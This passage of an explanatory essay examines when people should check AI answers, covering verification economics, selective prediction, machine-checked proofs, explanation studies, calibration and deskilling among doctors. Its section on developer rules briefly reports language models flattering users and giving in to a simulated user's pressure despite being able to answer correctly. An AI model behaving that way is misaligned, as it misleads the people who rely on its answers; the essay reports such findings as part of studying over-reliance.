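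For a single decision she still needs one value for a, and she can use the average of all the values she thinks possible because her expected cost changes linearly with a. If she considered every accuracy equally likely before the test, that average is now (19 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 91%, which makes her check worth about $18. If she had used 95% instead, she would have valued the check at $1 and skipped it, even though it was worth making at $10. She may have good reason to start from a more favourable view, for example if independent testers have tried the same version on thousands of similar questions.

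She can't estimate f this way. If she looks over 20 right answers and overturns none, her true rate could still be as high as 14%, since at that rate she would have about a 5% chance of overturning none (0.86²⁰). The value of her check depended on whether the rate was 2% or 0.5%. Without hundreds of trials, the best she can do is keep f low by overturning an answer only when she finds a definite reason, such as a sentence in the official guidance that contradicts it.

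She may also catch a smaller share of errors than she thinks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who reviewed a step-by-step record of an AI agent's work missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

### Losses that are permanent, or that fall on somebody else

L is the average loss that remains after she has done what she can to put things right. Suppose an agent books the wrong $400 flight. If she would notice in time for a full refund nine times out of ten, L is about $40 plus some annoyance. If the ticket is non-refundable, L is $400, and the same check is worth ten times as much. A loss she couldn't recover from should count for more than its dollar amount. For someone with $5,000 in savings, losing all of it is more than ten times as bad as losing $500. Permanent losses also make trial and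 error a risky way to learn how accurate a system is.

When the loss falls on someone else, the person deciding whether to check may use the wrong L. Suppose a tax preparer's mistake costs her client $1,000 but costs her only $100 in lost business. The better check, for which the bracket is 0.015, is worth about $15 to the client and $1.50 to her. If the check takes $5 of her time, she will skip it.

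Huang and colleagues study this conflict between workers and their employers. In their model, a worker who weighs her own costs rationally may still check less than her employer would want. They also find that her behaviour can change abruptly. For a worker who bears the full $1,000 loss from a wrong result, a $15 check is worth $15.25 if she overturns 0.5% of right answers, so she should check every case. If she overturns 0.6%, the check is worth $14.30, so she should check none. Her expected cost hardly changes, but the number of wrong results jumps from about 35 to 50 per 1,000.

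A better system can have the same effect. In the model, it can tempt workers who are poor at checking to stop doing the work themselves and accept all its output, which may leave the employer worse off than before. The problem is worse if workers overestimate the system's accuracy. If they underestimate it, they do more of the work by hand and lose some of the benefit.

### Errors that many users share

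The rule treats each decision separately, but thousands of people may use the same system. Suppose 1,000 clinics ask it the same kind of question, and each has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer. If the errors are independent, about ten clinics will get wrong answers. If the errors all come from a single fault that the system has a 1% chance of having, either every clinic gets a wrong answer or none does. The expected number of wrong answers is ten in both cases, so the bracket stays the same. But the harm may differ, because a region's hospitals could treat the patients of ten misinformed clinics but would struggle with those of 1,000. A clinic that finds a shared fault can also warn the others, so its check can prevent many more errors than its own.

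A falling error rate can also mislead a regulator if usage grows. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by 50%.

Errors that AIs have in common are especially damaging when the checker makes them too. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine AI workers that vote on an answer. In one of its settings, each worker is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in one case out of ten, something misleads them all and each is wrong 90% of the time. Overall, the majority is wrong in 11.8% of cases. A separate AI verifier that is wrong 2% of the time, even in the misleading cases, would reduce this to 2%. If the verifier is instead wrong in every misleading case, the error rate stays at 11.8%.

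In the same setting, unanimous votes are wrong 24% of the time and five-to-four votes 21%, because a misleading case tends to produce agreement. Someone who can have an independent verifier check only a few votes would therefore do more good here by choosing unanimous ones, even though close votes might seem the natural choice.

### Systems that hand hard cases back

Developers can build a system that answers the questions it is likely to get right and hands back the rest, so a user doesn't have to either accept every answer or check every one. This approach is called selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should decline to answer, based on how bad an error would be compared with declining. The share of questions a system answers is its coverage, and the error rate among those answers is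 its selective risk, which usually falls as coverage falls.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a simple way to choose which questions to hand back. In outline:

1. Collect questions with known answers, have the system answer them all, and give each answer an uncertainty score.
2. For each possible threshold, keep only the answers that score at or below it, and find the share that are wrong.
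3. Add a margin for chance to get an upper limit on the true error rate.
4. Choose the highest threshold whose upper limit is within the target.
5. In use, release answers that score at or below the threshold and send the others to a person.

Suppose a clinic wants no more than 5% of released answers to be wrong, and tests a system on 1,000 questions. The upper limits here are the top ends of Wilson intervals:

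| Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 800 | 24 | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| 900 | 45 | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% | 9.8% |

The clinic should let the system answer 800 of the 1,000 questions. People can then spend their time on the other 200, where the system made 56 of its 80 errors and got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. The limit on the error rate holds only if later patients resemble those in the test. Because it applies to the average, the error rate among recent travellers could still be higher.

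The method works only as well as its uncertainty score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared scores for a small model, Qwen-7B, on a set of science questions. The model answered the 80% of questions with the most favourable scores. When the score was based on the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words, 36.9% of its answers were wrong. When the score came from having the model check its own answer, 27.1% were wrong. If at most 10% of answers could be wrong, the model could answer 0.9% of the questions using the first score and 46.3% using the second. Self-checking helped less on a test of popular misconceptions, where it lowered the error rate from 44.4% to 39.5%, and another score based on word probabilities did better, at 37.5%. This would be expected if the model had learned the misconceptions, since it would then rate its own mistakes as correct.

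Selective prediction is based on how likely the system is to be wrong, but whether to hand a case back also depends on who will receive it. Suppose a mistake costs $1,000 and an accountant charges $20 a question. If she never makes mistakes, the system should hand her any question it has more than a 2% chance of getting wrong. If she is wrong 3% of the time on such questions, the threshold rises to 5%.

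In learning to defer, developers train a rule that makes this comparison case by case, using records of how well the person has done. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In the single-stage version, developers train the system and the rule together, so the system can specialise in the cases it will keep. In the two-stage version, they train only the rule and add it to a finished system, which suits a hospital that has bought its software.

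Most of these methods assume that the person is equally reliable all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou and Wynn, 2026) uses a record of the expert's recent successes and failures to predict how she will do on the next case. A radiologist might be right 95% of the time in the morning and 85% by the evening. A system that is right 90% of the time should then send her a typical case in the morning but decide it itself in the evening. In tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech, this approach adapted to changes in reliability better than earlier methods. It depends on finding out quickly whether the expert was right, which is easier in a test than in a clinic, where the answer may take months.

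### When a check can replace trust

Sometimes a check is so easy and reliable that a user hardly needs to know how accurate the system is. If d is almost 1 and f is almost 0, the expected loss from checking is close to c, whatever a is.

The best example comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into an intensive review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took him another year to repair. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published the first complete version that a computer can check. Dozens of AI agents wrote its 13 million lines in a programming language called Lean in 11 days. A small program at the centre of Lean, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic.

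*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours to produce a proof one-seventh as long as the first. No researcher directed the agents, but they had a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first proof.

A reader doesn't need to trust any of these agents, because Lean would have rejected a false step even if some of them had produced nonsense for hours. The agents' accuracy affects how long they take and how much computing they use, rather than how confident a reader can be in the finished proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading his own project to formalise the theorem, compiled Anthropic's first proof and checked it himself. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that this took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Lean's entire mathematics library, on a machine with 96 processor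 cores. That is a lot of computing, but very little compared with months of experts' time.

He still had to trust that the theorem in the code was really Fermat's, because a correct proof of the wrong statement would be useless. Somebody has to check this, and the statement is short enough for people to read. Anthropic also used a program to confirm that it matched the statement in Mathlib, the main community library of mathematical proofs in Lean.

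The checker can also be faulty. In July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that would have let a malicious author prove any statement, including a false one. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a few lines of nonsense that Lean had marked as correct. That trick exploited a fault outside the kernel, and anyone who asked Lean to list the proof's assumptions would have seen an extra one.

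These faults make independent checkers valuable. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes versions of the kernel written in several programming languages. These versions are unlikely to share a bug. Independent checking matters even more for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which runs to about 17 million lines and has no version that a person could read in full. Mathematicians now trust a few small programs, which many people can inspect and attack, instead of the agents.

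Automatic checking isn't always this cheap or good. Many AI systems use other language models to check their work, and *Sherlock* (2025) found that this could cost up to 53 times as much as running the system without a check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that a checker with the same faults as the system gives people false confidence.

For everyday questions, a user can look for answers that are hard to find but easy to check. A chatbot might take a minute to find the early-exit clause in a 60-page lease, and the tenant can read it in seconds. She can't check as easily that the lease has no such clause, because she would have to read all 60 pages.

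### A film, a tax deduction and a dose of paracetamol

Suppose the woman with the fever asks a chatbot three questions. She wants a film to watch in bed. She wants to know whether she can deduct the cost of her home office from her taxes. And she wants to know how much paracetamol she can take, given that she is also taking a cold remedy that may contain some. All the figures below are invented:

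| | Film | Tax deduction | Paracetamol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's accuracy (a) | 70% | 90% | 98% |
| Loss if wrong (L) | $20 | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Possible check | Read reviews | Read official guidance | Ask a pharmacist |
| Cost of check (c) | $5 | $20 | $10 |
| Errors corrected (d) | 30% | 60% | 95% |
| Right answers overturned (f) | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Most the check is worth | $0.40 | $84 | $1,802 |

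She should just watch the film. Reviews don't help much in predicting what she will enjoy, and even a perfect check would be worth only $6. The chatbot is least accurate here, but she has the least to lose, and she can switch the film off after 20 minutes.

She should check the tax answer. Accepting it unchecked has an expected cost of $200, and reading the guidance reduces that to $136. She could also ignore the chatbot and pay an accountant $150. If the accountant is right 98% of the time, the expected total is $190, which is worse than checking. But if L, the loss from a wrong answer, is more than about $3,400, the accountant's accuracy is worth the fee and she should pay it.

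The paracetamol answer is the most likely of the three to be right, but she has the most reason to check it because an overdose can permanently damage the liver. Asking the pharmacist is worthwhile as long as she values avoiding that harm at more than about $560, so she doesn't need to put an exact price on it.

With the same losses, she could in principle skip the pharmacist if the chatbot were right more than about 99.88% of the time. A 20-question test is far too short to show that. She would need to see it answer about 2,600 similar questions without an error, which would take longer than asking the pharmacist.

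## What helps people follow AI advice only when it is right?

A remedy for over-reliance should make people follow wrong advice less often without making them reject right advice more often. Making advice so tedious to open that nobody reads it would end over-reliance, but people would also miss the right advice. If a remedy makes people follow both right and wrong advice more often, or both less often, it hasn't helped them tell the two apart.

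According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), designers have mostly tried either to push users to consider the evidence for themselves or to help them understand the system and its reliability, usually by explaining its answers.

### Explanations

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that almost every type of explanation researchers have tested changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but doesn't necessarily make them better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

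Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found something similar among 623 lay people. Participants looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI system that was right about ten of them. Everyone saw the system's prediction and its confidence. Some people also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, a set of similar photographs, or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows how much the help changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

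| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more an explanation helped when the system was right, the more harm it did when the system was wrong. Written explanations raised accuracy most overall only because the system was right five times out of six. Compared with a bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when it was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If a is the system's accuracy, they help on balance when

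4.8a > 6.5(1 − a)

which is true when a is above about 58%. So written explanations fail the test, although these participants were better off with them. Even so, people with AI help averaged about 76% across all the formats, and they would have scored 83% by accepting every prediction.

MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. One explanation for a wrong melanoma diagnosis was that the two halves of the mole didn't match. Few moles are perfectly symmetrical, so someone without medical training would find this hard to dispute.

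Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and 25.8 points with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers describe experienced physicians as resilient to the system's mistakes. But physicians working alone put the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could hardly have lowered their accuracy much.

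*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 ideas to advance. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a recommendation from a language model, and some saw the same recommendation with written reasons. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to decide as it recommended than those who worked alone, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding written reasons made evaluators follow the recommendation more often but did not improve their decisions.

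Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that a newer version of the study found that recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with reasons did not. The reasons led evaluators to reject more ideas that an independent panel of experts thought should advance, apparently because the evaluators read the reasons instead of checking the proposal. In the 2025 version, both groups with AI did better than people working alone. It is therefore fairly clear that the explanations brought no benefit, but less clear how much harm they did. The panel is also an imperfect standard, since evaluators who disagreed with it may sometimes have spotted a good idea that the experts missed.

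*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also found in an experiment that narrative explanations made people rely somewhat more on an AI system's predictions. Their decisions were about as accurate as with the predictions alone, however persuasive the explanations were.

The best recent evidence in favour of explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases with scans. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

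But GPT-4 sometimes gave different diagnoses in different formats. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a brief answer, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also had better advice. The reasoning still appeared to help after a statistical adjustment for this, but it made no significant difference when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

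It is doubtful that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helps physicians identify its errors, although the researchers conclude that it does. Radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when they saw the reasoning and 25.0–30.6% of the time when they saw a brief answer. Another group saw a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. Doctors make such lists to avoid settling on one answer too early, yet this group adopted GPT-4's first choice 63–80% of the time when it was wrong. GPT-4 got different cases wrong in different formats, so the comparison is rough, but the list clearly didn't protect the group from its errors.

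### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Explanations can reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is much easier than working it out, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). This is because a check is worth doing only if its benefit exceeds its cost, and some explanations lower the cost. Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that she can end her lease early, and checking this is worth $15 to her. If she has to read all 60 pages of the lease, which takes $30 of her time, she should skip the check. If the chatbot names the page and the clause, checking may cost her $1, and she should do it. If it explains only that landlords usually allow this, she would still have to read the whole lease to check, though the explanation may sound just as good.

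In Lane and colleagues' setting, an evaluator could check a reason such as "the budget leaves out staff costs" by turning to one page of the proposal, but she would not know where to look to check "the idea lacks scalability."

A correct explanation can also mislead people. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of chest X-rays, people did better with explanations when the explanation and the AI's diagnosis were both right or both wrong. A correct explanation attached to a wrong diagnosis led people to agree with the diagnosis. A user who confirms that there is a shadow on the lung may forget to ask whether it means pneumonia.

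Links to sources are promising because they give people something to check. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. But most people don't open the sources, so they don't get this benefit.

### Answering first and being made to think

A system can also wait to show its suggestion until the user has given her own answer. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning people to one of two orders. Some judged each photograph alone, then judged it again after seeing the AI's suggestion. Others judged it with the suggestion first, then again with the suggestion hidden. When the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they had seen its suggestion first.

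This shows that answering first reduces over-reliance, but people who have committed to an answer may also resist correct advice, as Schemmer and colleagues suspected. In Everett and colleagues' study, clinicians scored slightly higher when the AI gave its opinion first. Answering first probably suits people who know enough to give a useful first answer. If the woman with the fever writes down "flu" because a form requires an answer, she may defend a guess she would otherwise have dropped.

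Answering first is an example of what researchers call cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. Other designs ask people to reflect on the advice after they receive it. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate. The gain in accuracy matters because a design that only made people less willing to take advice would normally lower accuracy when most of the advice was right. Zheng and colleagues cite another study, in which questions that prompted people to reason about a model's answer helped them recognise flawed claims.

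Making people think harder doesn't always improve their decisions, and giving them more evidence won't help much if they don't know how to weigh it. In a proposed approach called "evaluative AI," systems present evidence about the options instead of recommending one. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested such a system and found that people who used it decided no better than those who had no AI or another kind of AI support. They were also significantly slower than people with no AI and people who received only recommendations.

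### Where a summary appears

Many websites place an AI summary near the material it summarises, and the order in which people read the two affects what they conclude. Wang and colleagues asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products based on their descriptions. Participants then read an AI summary of each product's reviews and some of the reviews, rating the product again after each. Half read the summary first, and the rest read the reviews first. The researchers had edited the summaries to be either positive or negative, whatever the reviews said.

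On a five-point scale, a summary moved people's attitudes in its direction by about 0.9 points when they read it before the reviews and by about 0.4 when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, so they may not have noticed how much a summary had affected them.

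The experiment measures influence rather than over-reliance, because there was no right opinion of the dog leash. But readers who have already seen the reviews are better able to notice when a summary is wrong, so putting the summary last seems a sensible way to protect people who read the reviews anyway. It does little for those who want a summary so they can skip the reviews, which is presumably most people.

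### Clarifying questions

If the chatbot had asked the woman with the fever whether she had travelled recently, it would have learned about her trip to the tropics. Clarifying questions can make answers better, and Zheng and colleagues investigated whether they also change how carefully people read the answers.

In one study, a chatbot gave each of the 180 participants three plans for tasks such as choosing a flat or buying and installing a smart lock. Each task had a list of requirements. One plan met them all, and the other two each broke one. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences.

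| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Without questions, people accepted right plans more often than wrong ones by 22 points. With questions, they accepted more of both, but the gap was 24 points, so they were hardly better at telling right plans from wrong ones.

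Some of the extra acceptance was justified. The chatbot fitted its plans to the preferences people had stated, whereas people who had answered no questions got a random option and had more reason to ask for changes. But this doesn't explain why people overlooked mistakes more often on topics the chatbot had asked about. For example, the chatbot might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock herself, and then recommend one that would arrive in two weeks when she needed it within one. People pointed out the mistake in 23% of such plans, compared with 37% when the mistake concerned a topic the chatbot hadn't asked about. They seem to have assumed the chatbot had dealt with anything they had discussed.

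The questions are still worth asking, because a wrong diagnosis based on incomplete information is worse than a plan that nobody reads closely. A chatbot might get the benefit at less risk by listing the user's requirements beside its answer and stating how it met each one, which would make an unmet requirement easier to spot.

### Reminders and feedback

Companies often put a warning under the text box that the chatbot can make mistakes. The warning is the same for every answer, so it gives users no reason to doubt one answer more than another. If it has any effect, it will tend to reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Users will also soon learn to ignore a warning that appears beside hundreds of correct answers.

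General advice to be careful has a poor record too. The doctors in Pakistan were trained to evaluate AI output but still did much worse with flawed advice than with good advice. In Zheng and colleagues' study, 143 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details themselves when working with AI, and the instructions told everyone to compare each plan with the requirements. They still accepted between two-fifths and half of the wrong plans. A specific warning, for example that a symptom checker often misses dengue in people who have just returned from the tropics, is more likely to pass the test because it applies to only some answers.

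Feedback on results can teach a user where a system fails. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, feedback combined with payment helped people follow AI advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong, though the payment may explain part of the effect. The quiz players could also see which systems had been right, and they became much better at choosing between AI teammates that disagreed.

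Outside a laboratory or a quiz, feedback is often late or one-sided. Someone who always follows a system never finds out how well her own answer would have worked. Similarly, the doctors described by Vinas and colleagues rarely saw a "highly sensitive" patient go without the drug.

Feedback to users should also give the AI's accuracy for each kind of case rather than overall. In the earlier example of a clinic with routine and unusual cases, the AI was right 90.4% of the time overall. A doctor who saw only that figure would follow the AI even on the unusual cases, which she judges better than it does.

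### How useful is a system's stated confidence?

People would need most of these remedies less if a system could indicate which of its answers were doubtful. Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system gives 100 answers with 80% confidence in each, about 80 of them are right.

Good calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. Each of these invented systems answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right:

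| | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 500 | 475 | 95% |
| | 65% | 500 | 325 | 65% |
| System B | 80% | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| System C | 99% | 500 | 475 | 95% |
| | 90% | 500 | 325 | 65% |

A common summary measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, weighted by the number of answers. It is zero for A and B. For C it is

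(0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 25) = 14.5 points

Suppose a user would be right 75% of the time on either group of questions. With System A, she can follow the confident answers and use her own for the rest, which gets her 475 + 375 = 850 right. System B's confidence never varies, so the best she can do is follow every answer and get 800. System C is overconfident, so if she takes its figures at face value, she will also follow every answer and get 800. But its confidence separates good answers from bad ones as well as A's does, so if she learned from feedback that its "90%" means 65%, she could get 850 with C too.

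A single confident mistake doesn't show that a system is badly calibrated. The quiz system was 90% confident when it wrongly answered "Willy Wonka", and even a well-calibrated system gets about one in ten such answers wrong. Comparing the confidence of two systems is also risky, because one system's answers at 95% confidence may be right less often than another's at 80%, as the quiz players once found.

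Measuring calibration takes many questions with known answers, and training can change the result. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the probabilities the model gave its answers matched its accuracy closely before the final stages of training and less closely afterwards. GPT-4 is long out of date, but its example still shows why a developer has to measure calibration on the finished product. Leading models also differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know an answer, which suggests that users shouldn't assume they are all equally good at recognising what they don't know.

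### Saying "I'm not sure"

Most users never see a chatbot's confidence as a percentage, so they have to judge it by the chatbot's wording. Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which people relied less on a language model's answers when the model expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but this may be flu."

Whether this helps depends on when the doubt appears. If System A added "I'm not sure" to the 500 answers it was 65% confident in, the user could use her own judgment when she saw the phrase. If the system added it to answers at random, she would reject right answers as readily as wrong ones. If it added the phrase to all 1,000 answers, it would be no more useful than the line under the text box. Medical chatbots that end every reply by recommending a doctor have this problem. The woman with the fever needs to know whether the chatbot is recommending a doctor because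 of what she typed or because it always does.

### What developers say their models should do

Two leading developers have published rules on how their models should express confidence. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, the model should acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution also treats needless warnings and caveats as a failure. OpenAI's Model Spec, as of the end of 2025, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

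The ranking is sensible, but it isn't enough to decide when a model should answer. As with the scoring of guesses, that depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. For example, a wrong dose of paracetamol is much worse than a wrong film recommendation.

Both documents tell models not to flatter users. The constitution asks for honest assessments delivered tactfully, and the Model Spec says the facts in an answer shouldn't change with how a user phrases the question. The constitution also accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone wants a piece of code but doesn't want to learn to write it. The Model Spec discourages behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model.

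The constitution's standard for reliance is reasonable but hard to apply, because a model usually can't find out what a user would endorse on reflection. The standard also concerns whether people want to depend on a system, whereas over-reliance means following particular answers that are wrong. Nobody would endorse that on reflection, but users don't know at the time which answers are wrong.

Naveed and Fain's experiments bear on compliance with these rules, though they weren't designed to test it. When a simulated user repeatedly pressured OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the model was right much more often if instructed to put accuracy first than it was by default. So it could have resisted much of the pressure it gave in to. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions far more often than people did, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to one company.

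### Would users choose the better system?

Companies have a commercial reason to build systems that people enjoy, but people don't always enjoy designs that protect their judgment. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), interventions that force people to engage with a decision significantly reduce over-reliance compared with showing advice and explanations at once, but people rate the experience significantly lower. By contrast, Zheng and colleagues' clarifying questions made people more satisfied with the chatbot but led them to accept more wrong plans.

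Users' ratings of an AI system can also stay about the same when its influence on them grows. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three stocks that could defensibly be ranked in several ways, discuss them with an AI system that argued for a particular ranking, and rank them again. When the system tailored its arguments to a person's circumstances and values, the share of people who reconsidered their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. People who heard the tailored arguments didn't rate the system as noticeably more correct, trustworthy or likeable, but they did report feeling more influenced, so being aware of the influence wasn't enough to prevent it.

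What people like and what serves them don't always conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the default. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool may also care more about its doctors' accuracy than about their enjoyment of the tool, and it can ask for evidence that the tool improves accuracy before paying.

A company that judges its product by users' behaviour may not discover the conflict even if it wants to. Suppose it tries out clarifying questions and finds that people are more satisfied, decide faster and ask for fewer changes. It would see the same figures if the answers had got better. To find out whether people have also stopped noticing mistakes, it has to plant some, as Zheng and colleagues did.

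## What is lost when control is handed over, and can it be taken back?

The rule for deciding whether to check an AI judgment compares the time and effort of one check with the harm it would prevent. It leaves out losses that build up over many decisions. Someone who stops making a certain kind of decision may get worse at it, supervise the system less closely, and find it hard to go back to deciding for herself. When the system makes a mistake, it may also be unclear who should be held responsible.

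### Does relying on AI wear away skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the share of examinations in which they find at least one is a standard measure of their skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021. From then on, the system was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations without AI in roughly the three months before and after its arrival:

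| | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points). The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

If the doctors really did get worse, trials of such systems may exaggerate their benefits. A trial that began after the AI was introduced would show a gain of about three points from using it, even though the doctors had done at least as well before they had it.

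But nobody assigned patients at random to the earlier or later period. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the drop, but the groups may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took many more patients from their waiting lists. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as we would expect if their earlier rates had been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found, the ones most likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

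It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or just paid less attention. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors become less focused and motivated once they are used to AI, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. The difference matters because a doctor can start paying attention again at once but needs time to relearn a lost skill. Scimex quotes Omer Ahmad, a specialist who wasn't involved in the study, as calling it "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling. He may be right, but the drop in performance that the study found has more than one possible cause.

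Programmers worry about losing skill too. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents were concerned about losing their understanding of their own code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents, and 51% said they sometimes work without one to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. These answers don't show whether the developers' skills have declined.

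However, Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of examinations where doctors detected adenomas by 8.1 percentage points. Even if part of this gain is illusory, as their own study may imply, a patient may still be better off with a good AI system and a doctor whose skills have declined slightly than with a practised doctor alone. The decline matters most when the system is off, or when it is wrong and the doctor is supposed to notice.

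### Checking needs the skill that delegation wears away

Many people have forgotten how to do long division, which does them little harm because calculators are cheap and almost never wrong. But when an AI system makes mistakes, somebody still needs the skill to catch them. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the less often an automated system fails, the less practice people get at catching the failures that remain.

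The earlier rule for valuing a check shows how this can trap someone. Suppose a wrong result costs $1,000 and a check costs $30. A practised doctor catches 60% of the system's errors and overturns 0.5% of its right answers, while an out-of-practice doctor catches 20% and overturns 2%. A check is then worth this much:

| | System is right 95% of the time | System is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
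| Practised doctor | $25 | $86 |
| Out-of-practice doctor | −$9 | $13 |

At first the system is right 95% of the time, so a check that costs $30 isn't worth making, even for a practised doctor. She sensibly stops checking, and a year later she is out of practice. Then the hospital buys a new scanner, and the system's accuracy falls to 85%. If she had kept her skill, it would now be worth checking every case. Because she is out of practice, her check is worth only $13, so by the rule she should keep accepting the system's answers, although it now makes three times as many mistakes. She may not discover that it has got worse, because she isn't checking.

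She followed the rule each time and still ended up worse off, because the rule left out the value of each check as practice. Suppose checking one case in ten would have kept her skilled, at a cost of about $500 over 1,000 cases. If the system's accuracy then fell, her skill would be worth about $56,000 over the next 1,000 cases. The practice would be worthwhile if the chance of such a fall was more than about 1%.

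Nobody knows how much practice is enough, though. After the AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of the examinations in the study without it, but their unassisted detection rate fell. If the AI caused the drop, days without it aren't enough, and hospitals may also need to measure how well doctors do on those days.

### How supervision changes with experience

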